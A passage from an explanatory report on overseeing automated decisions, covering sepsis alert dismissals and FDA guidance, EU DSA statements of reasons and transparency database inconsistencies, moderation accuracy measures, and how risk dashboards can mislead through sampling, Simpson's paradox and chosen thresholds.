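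The 60% figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the team ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which excluded between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases. If the excluded cases in Michigan count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there. The excluded patients met the definition of sepsis within an hour, so no model could have given much warning, but a risk committee would still want to know how many there were.

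When the model was right, it usually flagged the patient before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. The typical lead was 1.4 hours in Atlanta and 7.1 hours in Michigan. These leads are encouraging, but they probably overstate how far ahead of the staff the model was. Doctors can suspect sepsis before they order anything, and the alerts were live during the study, so some of the orders may have been responses to them.

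### What a dismissal means

In Michigan, 87 of every 100 flagged patients didn't develop sepsis, so a nurse with perfect judgement would dismiss 87% of such alerts. But nurses who get so many false alarms could also learn to stop reading them. If every alert concerned a different patient, about one nurse in four would get only false alarms in their first ten alerts. The dismissal rate alone, like the override rate, therefore can't show whether a nurse has perfect judgement or has stopped reading.

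The recorded reason narrows down the possibilities, but each of COMPOSER's answers can still mean several things:

| What the nurse does | What may have happened | What the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses "no infection suspected" | The nurse examined the patient and found another cause, or just wanted the alert to go away | Did the nurse record an examination? Did anyone order a culture later? |
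| Chooses "treatment or workup already in progress" | The alert was right but late, or the patient was on antibiotics for something else | When did a doctor order the antibiotics, and why? |
| Chooses "will notify a physician" | The nurse made the call, or meant to and was interrupted | Did a call or a new order follow? |
| Closes the chart without answering | The nurse opened it for another reason, had an emergency or no longer reads alerts | How many alerts did this nurse get during the shift? |

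Alerts about patients already in treatment cause the most confusion in statistics, so they need their own category. Counting them as false alarms makes the model look less accurate than it is, while counting them as successes makes it look more useful than it is, because the staff already knew about the problem.

Choosing "Will notify a physician" silences the alert for 12 hours, even though it looks like the safest answer in the log. If the nurse is interrupted and never makes the call, the alert stays silent and the physician isn't told. The hospital could bring the alert back after 30 minutes unless someone records a call or an order.

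Nurses in a hurry may also pick whichever answer is quickest. The hospital can test this by changing the order of the buttons on half its wards. If "no infection suspected" is chosen much more often on the wards where it moves to the top, the recorded reasons partly reflect the layout of the screen.

Checking dismissed alerts against what happened next is hard because clinicians' responses affect which patients are recorded as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. If a nurse wrongly dismisses an alert and nobody orders a culture, the patient may have sepsis but can't meet this definition, so the dismissal will look correct in the data. A false alert can also look correct if it prompts a cautious doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for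 another reason.

Lenders have the same difficulty with refused loans, but a hospital is better off because the patient is still in its care. It can draw a random sample of dismissed alerts, including those with no follow-up culture, and ask an experienced clinician to read the charts. The reviewer should first see only what the nurse could have known at the time. Otherwise the lactate result from 13:55 will make the noon decision look worse than it was.

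### When the FDA treats an alert as a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also links explanations to the time a clinician has. Software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and its maker may then need the agency's clearance or approval before selling it. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from this regime. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance published in January, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript, gives the full text. To stay outside device regulation, software must meet four conditions:

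| Condition | Example from the guidance | How a sepsis alert does |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't process medical images, or signals or patterns from measuring devices | A single glucose test is acceptable, but readings from a continuous monitor aren't | It depends on the data. The FDA treats hourly pulse and oxygen readings as a pattern |
| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Laboratory results, discharge summaries, clinical guidelines | It may pass, unless it uses patterns |
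| It supports a professional's decision without directing it | A list of treatment options passes, but a specific diagnosis generally doesn't | It fails, because an alarm for sepsis is a specific diagnostic output |
| It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software | A list of treatments that shows how the patient matches the guidelines | It fails, because the decision is time-critical |

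For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software and for which patients, which inputs it needs, how they built and tested it, and on what data. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and flag missing or unexpected values. To avoid overloading the reader, the FDA recommends showing the most important information first, with more detail available on request.

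A sepsis alert could do all of this and still be regulated as a device. The FDA considers a clinician making a critical, time-sensitive decision unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and says urgency makes automation bias worse. Its guidance lists software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. Vendors therefore can't avoid device regulation for these alerts by improving the explanation, because the FDA accepts an explanation as a reason for lighter regulation only if the clinician has time to use it.

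A nurse can't tell whether a new alert leaves hours for review or only minutes. The typical lead at one site was seven hours, and in Atlanta a quarter of correct alerts came no more than 36 minutes before clinicians acted.

The line is less clear for other software. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules against a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicts trouble within 24 hours, it is a device the FDA intends to oversee. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency moved its objection to time-critical use from the third condition to the fourth but left "time critical" undefined. The developer of a tool that warns of deterioration within three days therefore has to guess whether the FDA will oversee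 it, or ask the agency.

The guidance isn't binding, and the sepsis example doesn't prove that any particular product has been through FDA review. A hospital has to ask its vendor whether a product has been reviewed.

### The end of the model card

From January 2025, a US federal rule called HTI-1 required certified health-record software that supplied a predictive tool to give hospitals and other users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. These covered who built and funded the tool, its intended patients, training data, known risks, test results and maintenance plans. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

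Both duties end when a new rule called HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, a date given in the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, first proposed eliminating 34 of its 60 certification criteria, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The final rule eliminated 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). ONC dropped many of its proposed cuts but kept the one that removes the model card requirement.

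According to the blog post *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), ONC reasoned that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. The government expects savings of $1.55 billion from the whole rule (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*), so the figure doesn't show what the cards cost.

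ONC's first point is believable, since the nurse at noon had no use for a list of training data. A large majority of the public comments still opposed removing the cards, and some commenters pointed out that the real readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. These teams do need the information, and thousands of nurses can benefit from a committee reading a card once. For example, if the committee learns before buying a sepsis model that its inputs include antibiotics, it can ask whether the model will mostly flag patients whom doctors are already treating.

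To keep a tool outside device regulation, a developer must still let clinicians review the basis for a recommendation. Nonalgorithmic therefore slightly overstates its case when it argues that only the nondiscrimination rule now remains at federal level for tools outside FDA review. The FDA's suggestions for supporting clinicians' review include describing the intended patients, the data and the test results, but these are only recommendations, and they don't cover who paid for the tool or who will maintain it.

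Hospitals can write the 31 attributes into their contracts and require an updated set with every new version of the model, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group can probably insist on this, while a small rural hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Hospitals also have to monitor the tools themselves, because the federal certification rules will no longer require developers to.

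Nonalgorithmic also urges hospitals to keep records of their own reviews, citing a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI hadn't. Some of these may have been difficult cases that the AI was right to leave to clinicians, so the AI didn't necessarily make errors. The public learned about the pilot's problems partly because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records.

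### European hospitals wait until 2028

EU lawmakers considered a different approach for medical technology in this year's negotiations over the AI Act, but kept it under both the Act and the existing device regulations. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* reports that the political agreement of 7 May 2026 settled the question. The *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, describes the result as parallel requirements.

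The start date for medical devices, 2 August 2028, is a year later than originally planned, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Until then, a European hospital that buys a sepsis model as a medical device can't rely on the Act to make the vendor log the model's scores or design the alert for effective human oversight. If the hospital wants to reconstruct an afternoon like the one above, its contract has to require the vendor to record suppressed scores, silencing rules and the arrival times of results.

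## Content takedowns: statements of reasons and the EU's public database

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), online platforms must give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post, and file a copy in a public database. In the 180 days to early September 2026, 367 platforms submitted about 3.8 billion statements, according to the home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. That is about 245 a second, far more than people could write by hand.

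### One post, removed and restored

Suppose a user of a large social network writes "Nobody should attack them" about the residents of a refugee hostel. The network's software scores the post 0.97 for incitement to violence. It automatically removes posts that score at least 0.95 and sends those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a moderator.

| Step | What happens | What the DSA requires |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, 9 March, 18:02 | The classifier scores the post 0.97 | Nothing specific, since platforms may use software, moderators or both |
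| Label and action, 18:02 | The software labels the post "violence and incitement" and removes it | A ground in the law or in the platform's own terms |
| Notice, 18:03 | The user receives the reason | A statement of reasons (Article 17) |
| Filing, 10 March | The network sends an anonymised copy to the database | Filing "without undue delay" (Article 24(5)) |
| Appeal, 10 March | The user points out the word "Nobody" | An internal complaints system that doesn't decide by automated means alone (Article 20) |
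| Reinstatement, 12 March | A moderator reads the post and restores it | Prompt reversal of a wrong decision (Article 20) |
| Outside dispute | Unnecessary here, but open to the user if the appeal fails | Access to a certified dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform (Article 21) |
| Report | The network includes the removal in its half-yearly totals | Transparency reports, twice a year for the largest platforms (Article 42) |
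| Audit | An outside firm checks whether the network follows the rules | A yearly independent audit of the largest platforms (Article 37) |

The largest platforms are those with at least 45 million users in the EU. If someone had reported the post as illegal, Article 16 would have required the network to handle the report. Priority goes to reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that national authorities recognise for their expertise in illegal content.

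According to *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024), a statement of reasons must specify the restriction, the facts the platform relied on, any use of automation to find the post or decide about it, the law or rule the post broke, and how to challenge the decision. The explanation must be easy to understand but also precise and specific.

The DSA doesn't require a person to read the post before the software removes it. Article 20 requires human review only if the user complains, and that review can fail in the same way as an underwriter's, because a moderator could confirm the removal in four seconds without noticing the word "Nobody".

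### What the platform files

The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields of a database entry. The network might fill them in like this:

| Field | Required? | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on visibility, payments, service or account | At least one of the four | Removal of content |
| Facts and circumstances | Yes, up to 5,000 characters | "Our systems found content that breaks our rules" |
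| Ground | Yes | Incompatible with terms and conditions |
| Rule broken, with explanation | Yes, for this ground | "Community rules, section 4"; "The post encourages violence" |
| Also illegal? | No | Blank |
| Category | Yes, one of 16 | Violence |
| More specific keywords | No | Blank |
| Type of content | Yes | Text |
| Language | No | Blank |
| Dates of the post and the restriction | Yes | 9 March 2026; 9 March 2026 |
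| Countries where the restriction applies | Yes | All 27 EU members |
| Source | Yes | The platform's own initiative |
| Automated detection | Yes | Yes |
| Automated decision | Yes: fully, partially or not automated | Fully automated |
| Platform's reference number | Yes | R-58213 |

The entry leaves out the post, so readers can't tell that the removal was a mistake. It also has no field for the score, the threshold, the classifier's version or the words that most affected the score. A post that scored 0.951 and one that scored 0.999 could have identical entries, even though the first nearly went to a moderator.

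Omitting the text makes sense because entries mustn't contain personal data and a post can easily identify its author. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) cites a proposal by the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen to include web links or other identifiers where possible. The schema has a field for identifying content, but it currently accepts only product barcodes.

A regulator could use the reference number to ask the network for its own record of the decision, with the post, score and threshold, if the network kept one. The schema also has no field for an appeal or its result, so the entry doesn't show that a moderator reversed the decision on 12 March.

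### The same sentence, millions of times

Kaushal and colleagues examined the 131 million statements that 16 of the largest platforms, including shops and app stores, filed over ten days in November 2023. Platforms relied on their own terms rather than the law in 99.8% of them. The field for facts and circumstances mostly contained stock phrases. Facebook and Instagram used only two sentences there, one for content and one for accounts. TikTok wrote "The decision was taken pursuant to own-initiative investigations" in 98.5% of its statements, and Google Shopping used one standard text in 99.5%.

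AliExpress gave more specific reasons. For example, it told some sellers that they had selected the wrong brand name for a product. This suggests that platforms can give specific reasons on a large scale, although a wrong brand name is probably easier to explain than a decision that a joke counts as harassment.

Kaushal and colleagues doubt that stock phrases help users find the offending part of a post or argue an appeal, but leave open whether such phrases break Article 17. The database is indirect evidence on this point because the message a user receives may show the post and link to the appeal form, and the schema has no field for either. To check whether notices are clear and specific, a regulator should ask platforms for the messages themselves.

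### Who automates what

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million entries from eight social media platforms in the database's first 100 days, from September 2023 to January 2024. They compared the platforms' speed, grounds for action and use of automation, and checked the entries against each company's own transparency report.

TikTok marked 92% of its entries as fully automated. X, formerly Twitter, reported no automation, yet it also reported acting on every post on the day it appeared. But in its own report, X said software had carried out 36.5% of its actions on content and 74.3% of those on accounts. X also labelled 99.8% of the items it had acted on as synthetic media, a category meant for things like AI-generated images. X is much more likely to have filled in the form wrongly than to have removed almost nothing but synthetic media.

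Other mismatches may come from different readings of the same word. Meta reported that it removed 94% of the offending content on Facebook automatically, but it marked no database entries as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen "partially" because people check the accuracy of its systems. By that reading, a removal could count as partially automated even if nobody looked at the post.

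Papaevangelou and Votta studied 439 million entries from the same eight platforms over four months. They found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically and applied 99% of them across the whole EU or the slightly larger European Economic Area. But TikTok supplied 54% of the entries, so the overall automation figure mostly reflects TikTok.

Automated decisions also tended to be faster. When a TikTok restriction applied only in France, the median delay between the post and the restriction was more than 30 days, and moderators more often handled these cases. Moderators may not have caused the delay, since a restriction limited to one country may depend on national law, which makes the case harder, or may follow a complaint that arrived weeks after the post.

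None of the eight platforms had filled in the language of the content, so Papaevangelou and Votta couldn't directly find out, as they had hoped, whether platforms relied more on software in some languages than in others.

### Checking the database against the reports

Platforms used to publish their transparency reports in different formats and categories, so researchers had to compare them with the database by hand. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) describes a new machine-readable template, whose categories match those in the database. The first reports in this format were due in late February 2026 and cover the second half of 2025.

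For example, a researcher can now count the entries for that half-year where TikTok acted on its own initiative under its own terms, and compare the total with the corresponding figure in TikTok's report. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes this comparison for the eight platforms, using 630 million database entries.

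| Platform | Actions in the database (millions) | Actions in the platform's report (millions) | Database entries per 100 reported actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 107 |
| YouTube, ads | 48.98 | 48.25 | 102 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 95 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 91 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 65 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 4 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 3 |
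| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | 1 |
| X | 0 | 20.87 | 0 |

Some of the entries may be missing for a lawful reason. Article 17 exempts deceptive high-volume commercial content (spam), so a platform that counts spam removals in its report but not in the database will show a gap. This could explain part of the gap for YouTube and X, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

Snapchat's figures for user reports differ in the opposite direction. It attributed 1,755,538 entries in the database to reports under Article 16, but only 2,961 actions in its transparency report. It may have categorized the same removals differently in the two sources, but that would account for less than a tenth of the 19 million own-initiative actions missing from the database.

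The data on automation is also still inconsistent. Pinterest, LinkedIn and YouTube reported far more automation in their transparency reports than in the database. YouTube's two totals for ads almost match, but the shares it marked as automated are very different. The Commission's home page gives the share of fully automated decisions as 43%, but this figure can't be more reliable than the labels it is based on.

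Many entries also arrived late. TikTok took a median of 17.6 days to file, and X, which submitted almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, took 30.9. The DSA doesn't define "undue delay", but LinkedIn and Snapchat generally filed on the same day.

If the two figures differ, at least one is wrong or the platform counted different things. A match is weaker evidence than it appears because both figures come from the same company. The network in the example could count its removal of "Nobody should attack them" as a correct action against violence in both places, and the totals would still agree.

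### An accurate classifier that finds almost nothing

The new reports must also include three measures of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all the software's judgements that were right. Precision is the share of the posts it flagged that broke a rule, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts it flagged. For moderation of user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.92%, a precision of 86.35% and a recall of 0.15%.

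These seemingly contradictory numbers can all be true if rule-breaking is rare. Suppose they describe the same million videos. About 10,800 would break a rule. The software would catch 16 of those, miss the rest, and wrongly flag two or three other videos. Its accuracy would still be about 98.9%, the same as that of software that never flagged anything, because nearly all the videos would follow the rules.

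YouTube may have measured recall in an unusual way, because a system with the recall it reported would hardly be worth running. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% but a recall of only 52%. A regulator who sees a high accuracy figure should therefore also ask for precision and recall, and ask how the platform chose its sample.

Platforms had to break these measures down by all 24 official EU languages. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram did. LinkedIn covered 22 languages and X seven, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country figures are a poor substitute because a classifier could work well in French and badly in Dutch, and a single figure for Belgium wouldn't show the difference.

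### Uniform text and visible patterns

Critics argue that mass filing produces a lot of paperwork but no insight. ITIF, a US technology think tank critical of the DSA in general, analysed the entries for one day in July 2024 in its report *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act*. Many platforms had chosen the category "scope of platform service", which covered everything from nudity to unsupported languages. ITIF wanted the Commission to replace it with specific categories, separate illegal speech from harmful speech, and require platforms to say whether a post had broken the law.

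The Commission revised the categories in July 2025, but "scope of platform service" became "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which is no more specific. By September 2026, this new category was the most common in the database. Illegal and harmful speech still share a category, and the field for marking a post as also illegal is still optional.

Papaevangelou and Votta defend the database as a tool for "observability", meaning continuous scrutiny of platforms by many outsiders. They acknowledge that it lacks context and depends on what platforms choose to report. But before it existed, outsiders had only occasional totals and couldn't have discovered that X reported purely manual moderation in one place and widespread automation in another.

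Both sides are partly right, because they are considering different readers. A stock sentence is useless to someone who wants to know why their post disappeared, but it doesn't hinder a researcher who counts removals by date and country. Vague categories and doubtful automation labels do hinder the researcher. Studies so far provide much stronger evidence that platforms' accounts conflict than of what the platforms actually remove.

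Requiring the language and keyword fields and defining "partially automated" would be more useful than more varied explanations. A platform could have a language model write a different explanation for every post, but as with a credit memo, the stated reason might not be what caused the decision. Trujillo and colleagues also recommend that software check the reports for errors before publication, which would catch mistakes such as country codes in place of language codes.

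Outsiders also need the means to use the data. In October 2024, the documentation for *dsa-tdb*, the European Commission's free software package for analysing the database, recommended at least 4.1 terabytes of disk space for the full set of daily files. People without that much storage can use a public dashboard, but according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, they can't break its figures down by country or language.

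### Meta's appeal forms

The Commission has also examined whether users can realistically report posts and appeal. It opened proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024 and published preliminary findings in October 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content.

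On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's commitments to simplify reporting illegal content legally binding (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months, until the end of March 2027, to carry them out. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool in two clicks. People who appeal will get a text box for their arguments and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The commitments spared Meta a fine, according to CNA's *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier* (2026).

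The text box would be a real improvement for the user in the example, who could write "You missed the word 'Nobody.'" That is a complete argument, and a moderator with hundreds of cases in the queue might need to hear it. But the text box only helps if the moderator reads it, so Meta should log whether the moderator opened the user's comments and files.

In the wider proceedings, the Commission provisionally found on 3 December that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. One of its complaints is that users lacked adequate tools for reporting such ads (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now respond, and a final decision against it could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

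### What a trust-and-safety lead needs

A platform could send every notice on time and fill in every database field without learning how often it removes the wrong posts. Its trust-and-safety lead needs error rates for each language and policy. Suppose the platform removes 50,000 English posts and 2,000 Finnish ones for incitement in a month. Moderators recheck a random sample from each language and find that 4% of the English removals and 15% of the Finnish ones were wrong. The combined error rate is 4.4%, so someone who saw only that figure would miss the much higher rate in Finnish.

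The lead should then compare how well the classifier does on each policy in Finnish. If it does badly on incitement but well on nudity, it may be mishandling Finnish grammar. If it does badly on both, the team should also check the moderators' translations of the rules.

Disagreement between moderators is a separate measure. Suppose two moderators independently judge the same 1,000 posts, each removes 900, and they agree on 850. An agreement rate of 85% sounds good, but two people who each removed 90% of posts at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

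κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.85 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.17, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If moderators disagree this much about one policy but not about others, that policy is probably unclear, and retraining the classifier on their decisions would only make it reproduce their inconsistencies.

The lead also needs to know why moderators reverse decisions. The new transparency reports include totals for appeals, but these don't distinguish between classifier mistakes, moderator mistakes and cases in which the user supplied new information. The time until reinstatement also matters. The example post was down for three days, so if it was about a demonstration planned for 10 March, restoring it did little good.

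One reversal can also help the team find other mistakes. If the moderator records "missed negation" as the cause, the lead can search that classifier version's removals for posts with words such as "nobody", "never" or "don't" and have moderators check them. The network could then restore wrongly removed posts whose authors never appealed.

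## Dashboards for risk committees and supervisors

A risk committee that meets once a month can't read 10,000 loan files. It relies on a dashboard, which is a screen or regular report that summarizes decision records as counts, rates and alarms and lets the reader open individual cases. Whoever builds the dashboard decides what to count, what to compare it with and when to raise an alarm, and each of these choices can change the committee's conclusions even if every record is correct.

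### From records to rates

Suppose a bank refuses 4,000 of 10,000 applications in a month, or 40%. If 500 people applied four times each and were refused every time, while everyone else applied once, the bank refused 2,500 of 8,500 people, or 29%. A manager planning staffing levels needs the number of applications, but the share of people refused is a better guide to a customer's chance of getting a loan.

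Comparing recent months with older ones can also mislead. Many appeals against March decisions arrive after March, so the March reversal rate is lower on 1 April than it will be in June. A chart that compares March with January on 1 April will show an improvement even if nothing has changed. The bank should measure each month's reversal rate after the same interval, for instance 60 days after each decision.

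A small set of measures is enough for most purposes:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and automated share | Number of decisions, and the share that nobody reviewed | Risk committee, to see how much depends on the software |
| Error rate | Wrong decisions ÷ all decisions in a random sample | Risk committee and regulator; trust-and-safety lead, by language and policy |
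| Override and reversal rates | Decisions against the model's output, and decisions changed on appeal, each with its own denominator | Managers of underwriters, nurses or moderators |
| Shifts in inputs and leading reasons | This month's shares compared with a fixed reference month | Model team, which reports large shifts to the committee |
| Differences between groups | Each of the rates above, by group | Regulator and compliance staff |
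| Records with missing fields | Incomplete records ÷ all records, by type of decision | Auditors and regulator |

A nurse needs only one such figure during a shift, the share of the ward's alerts that turn out to be right.

For shifts in inputs, software often calculates the population stability index (PSI), which adds up the changes across bands of an input:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

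Suppose 50% of applicants used to have low card balances, 30% medium and 20% high, and the shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%. The population stability index (PSI) is 0.14. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026), a proposed scheme for monitoring explanations, sets the alarm at 0.20, so this shift wouldn't trigger it even though the share of applicants with high balances has nearly doubled. The index also doesn't show whether balances rose or fell, so the model team should also check the share of applicants in each band.

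If card balances are the leading reason for 30% of refusals one week and 45% the next, applicants may have more debt, the bank may have installed a new model, or someone may have changed the baseline for the attributions. The version fields in the decision records can rule out the last two. A reader who then opens 20 of these refusals at random might find several in which the address on a card account isn't the applicant's. The credit bureau may be mixing up people with the same name, as it did for the applicant with 622 points. The dashboard's rates could not reveal this error, so the link from a total to its cases is as important as the total.

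Alarm thresholds have to allow for chance. Suppose a platform rechecks 1,000 random removals a month and its true error rate stays at 5%. The sample will show an error rate above 6% about one month in 15. If the platform runs the same check for each of 40 combinations of language and policy, it will get two or three false alarms a month, and staff may start ignoring them. Raising the threshold to 7% cuts the false alarms to about one a year. But if the true error rate for one combination rises to 7%, the platform has only about an even chance of noticing in any given month.

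Rates are unsuitable for monitoring rare but serious harm. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's November framework for examiners suggests that banks monitor both average performance and infrequent events that could cause material harm. A single such event should trigger an alert, for example when an AI agent pays a loan into a stranger's account.

### Appeals count complaints

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts in a month. Users appeal 20,000 of the removals, and moderators reverse 8,000. The platform knows of 8,000 errors, or 0.8% of removals, and a dashboard could truthfully show that 99.2% of removals "stood".

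The platform then draws 1,000 removals at random, whether or not anyone appealed, and finds that 50 were wrong. That is 5%. The usual formula for a 95% interval, with p as the share of errors and n as the sample size, is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

This gives a range of 3.65% to 6.35%, so the platform probably removed between 36,500 and 63,500 posts by mistake, with 50,000 as the best estimate. Appeals uncovered about 8,000 of these, or one in six. Only 12,000 appeals failed, so at least 30,000 of the other 42,000 posts were never appealed.

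The 0.8% figure comes from appeals, so it depends on how many people complain. If the platform makes its appeal form harder to find and appeals fall by half, known errors will probably fall to about 0.4%, while the random sample will still show about 5%. Comparisons between groups have the same problem. If 5% of removals are wrong in both English and Finnish, but English speakers appeal three times as often, the dashboard will show about three times as many errors in English. A manager might then send extra trainers to the English team and none to the Finnish one.

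The interval accounts only for random sampling error, not for mistakes by the people who recheck the sample. If they catch 90% of wrong removals and wrongly object to 1% of correct ones, 50 objections in 1,000 removals imply a true error rate of about 4.5%. Estimating how many harmful posts the platform left up requires a separate sample of posts that stayed up.

### Better overall, worse for everyone

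An overall rate can improve while the rate in every group gets worse. Suppose a bank rechecks its refusals and estimates how many were wrong among salaried and self-employed applicants:

| | January: wrong refusals | June: wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 200 of 5,000 (4%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) |
| Self-employed | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 440 of 2,000 (22%) |
| All | 1,200 of 10,000 (12%) | 840 of 10,000 (8.4%) |

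The bank got worse at judging both groups, but its overall error rate fell by almost a third because far fewer of the refusals in June involved self-employed people, whose files it finds harder to judge. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The mix could also have changed for a worrying reason. For instance, self-employed people might have stopped applying because they heard that the bank was likely to refuse them.

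The bank can correct for the mix by applying the June rates to the January applicants. With half the refusals in each group, the June rate would have been 13.5%, up from 12%. The dashboard should show this adjusted rate next to the ordinary one, because the ordinary rate still shows how many people the bank wrongly refused.

The adjustment works only for the groups the bank chose to separate. A further split, such as by region, could show a different pattern, and in very small groups the rate can change sharply with a single error. If a region has 30 self-employed applicants and the bank wrongly refuses three, one more mistake raises the rate from 10% to 13%. The bank should therefore fix its main groups in advance, so that no one can keep changing them until the trend looks good. It should also show the number of cases behind each rate and let the reader try other splits.

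### When averages hide the reasons

Dashboards often include a chart of which inputs matter most to a model, based on attributions averaged over thousands of people. Suppose a high card limit adds 25 points to the scores of applicants who hardly use their cards and takes 25 points off the scores of those who have borrowed heavily. If half the applicants are in each group, the average effect is zero, and the card limit would appear unimportant on the chart even though it moves every score by 25 points.

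Many tools avoid this by ignoring the plus and minus signs before averaging. The card limit's average is then 25, but the chart no longer shows that the limit helps some people and hurts others. A model-wide ranking is also a poor guide to individual refusals, because rare reasons remain hard to see. If 1% of applicants lose 200 points for a past bankruptcy and nobody else is affected, the average for bankruptcy is 2 points. An input that moves everyone's score by 5 points will rank higher, even though bankruptcy could easily be the main reason for refusing the applicants who have been bankrupt.

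According to the FSI, global explanations matter mostly to developers, validators and regulators, while local ones matter mostly to customers. But a regulator who investigates a complaint or suspects discrimination needs both.

The FSI also mentions a chart that can reveal effects an average would hide. For each of many applicants, the software varies one input, holds the rest fixed, and plots the resulting scores as a line. In the card limit example, half the lines would slope up and half down, while their average would be flat. As with SHAP, some of the altered records may be impossible, so the bank should draw each line only over plausible values.

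A simpler addition is a count of how often the bank gave each input as a reason for refusing a loan. Bankruptcy might appear in only 2% of refusal letters, but the committee could open those letters and see whom they affected.

### Targets and green lights

People can change a measure without improving what it is supposed to measure, and a target gives them a reason to. Suppose a platform receives 20,000 appeals and reverses 40% of them, and the manager of its appeals team has to bring that rate down to 30%. Better first decisions might achieve this, but so would rejecting 2,000 valid appeals. The dashboard would show 30% either way. To tell the difference, the platform can order a blind second review of a random sample of rejected appeals.

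Targets for complete records can fail even more easily. If a bank makes the "reason" field compulsory, the share of missing reasons may fall from 10% to zero because underwriters type "n/a". The dashboard should count entries that give no reason as missing.

An organisation can also make itself look good by choosing the threshold for success. Pathak describes a fraud-detection system at an unnamed financial company. The system was right 98.46% of the time and its compliance dashboards were green, but when auditors asked about a declined transaction, the company couldn't explain it to the required standard. Pathak proposes tracking an "explainability debt score", the share of sampled decisions whose explanations fall below a quality threshold. Quality depends on how much of the prediction the eight largest SHAP contributions cover, how well SHAP and LIME agree, and how stable the explanations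 are over time. An explanation could score well on all three even if the input data were wrong, for example if the file contained another person's card balances.

The company's compliance, technical and business staff set the threshold at 0.75 after consulting outside lawyers. On the day of the audit, 115 of 500 sampled decisions (23%) had quality scores below it. If 60 of those had scored between 0.70 and 0.75, a threshold of 0.70 would have cut the figure to 11% without improving any of the explanations. A committee can guard against this by asking who chose the threshold and when, and by looking at the results for a stricter and a looser one.

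The case study also shows why someone else should recalculate such figures. Pathak calls 23% a breach, although the limit was 25%. The study reports that the score rose by 0.8 percentage points a week, but a rise from 11% to 23% in 51 weeks is about a quarter of a point a week. It also attributes 18 of the 23 points to transactions above $10,000. These made up only 12% of the volume, so they could contribute at most 12 points in a representative sample. But they made up at least 40% of the sample used, and the formula doesn't correct for this. The study is weak evidence that the score works, though the underlying worry about green dashboards is reasonable.

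A dashboard can also reassure people simply because it is convenient. Extra effort can discourage people from correcting an AI's mistakes, and committee members may likewise accept the green light on the front page if they have to click through five screens to reach a case.

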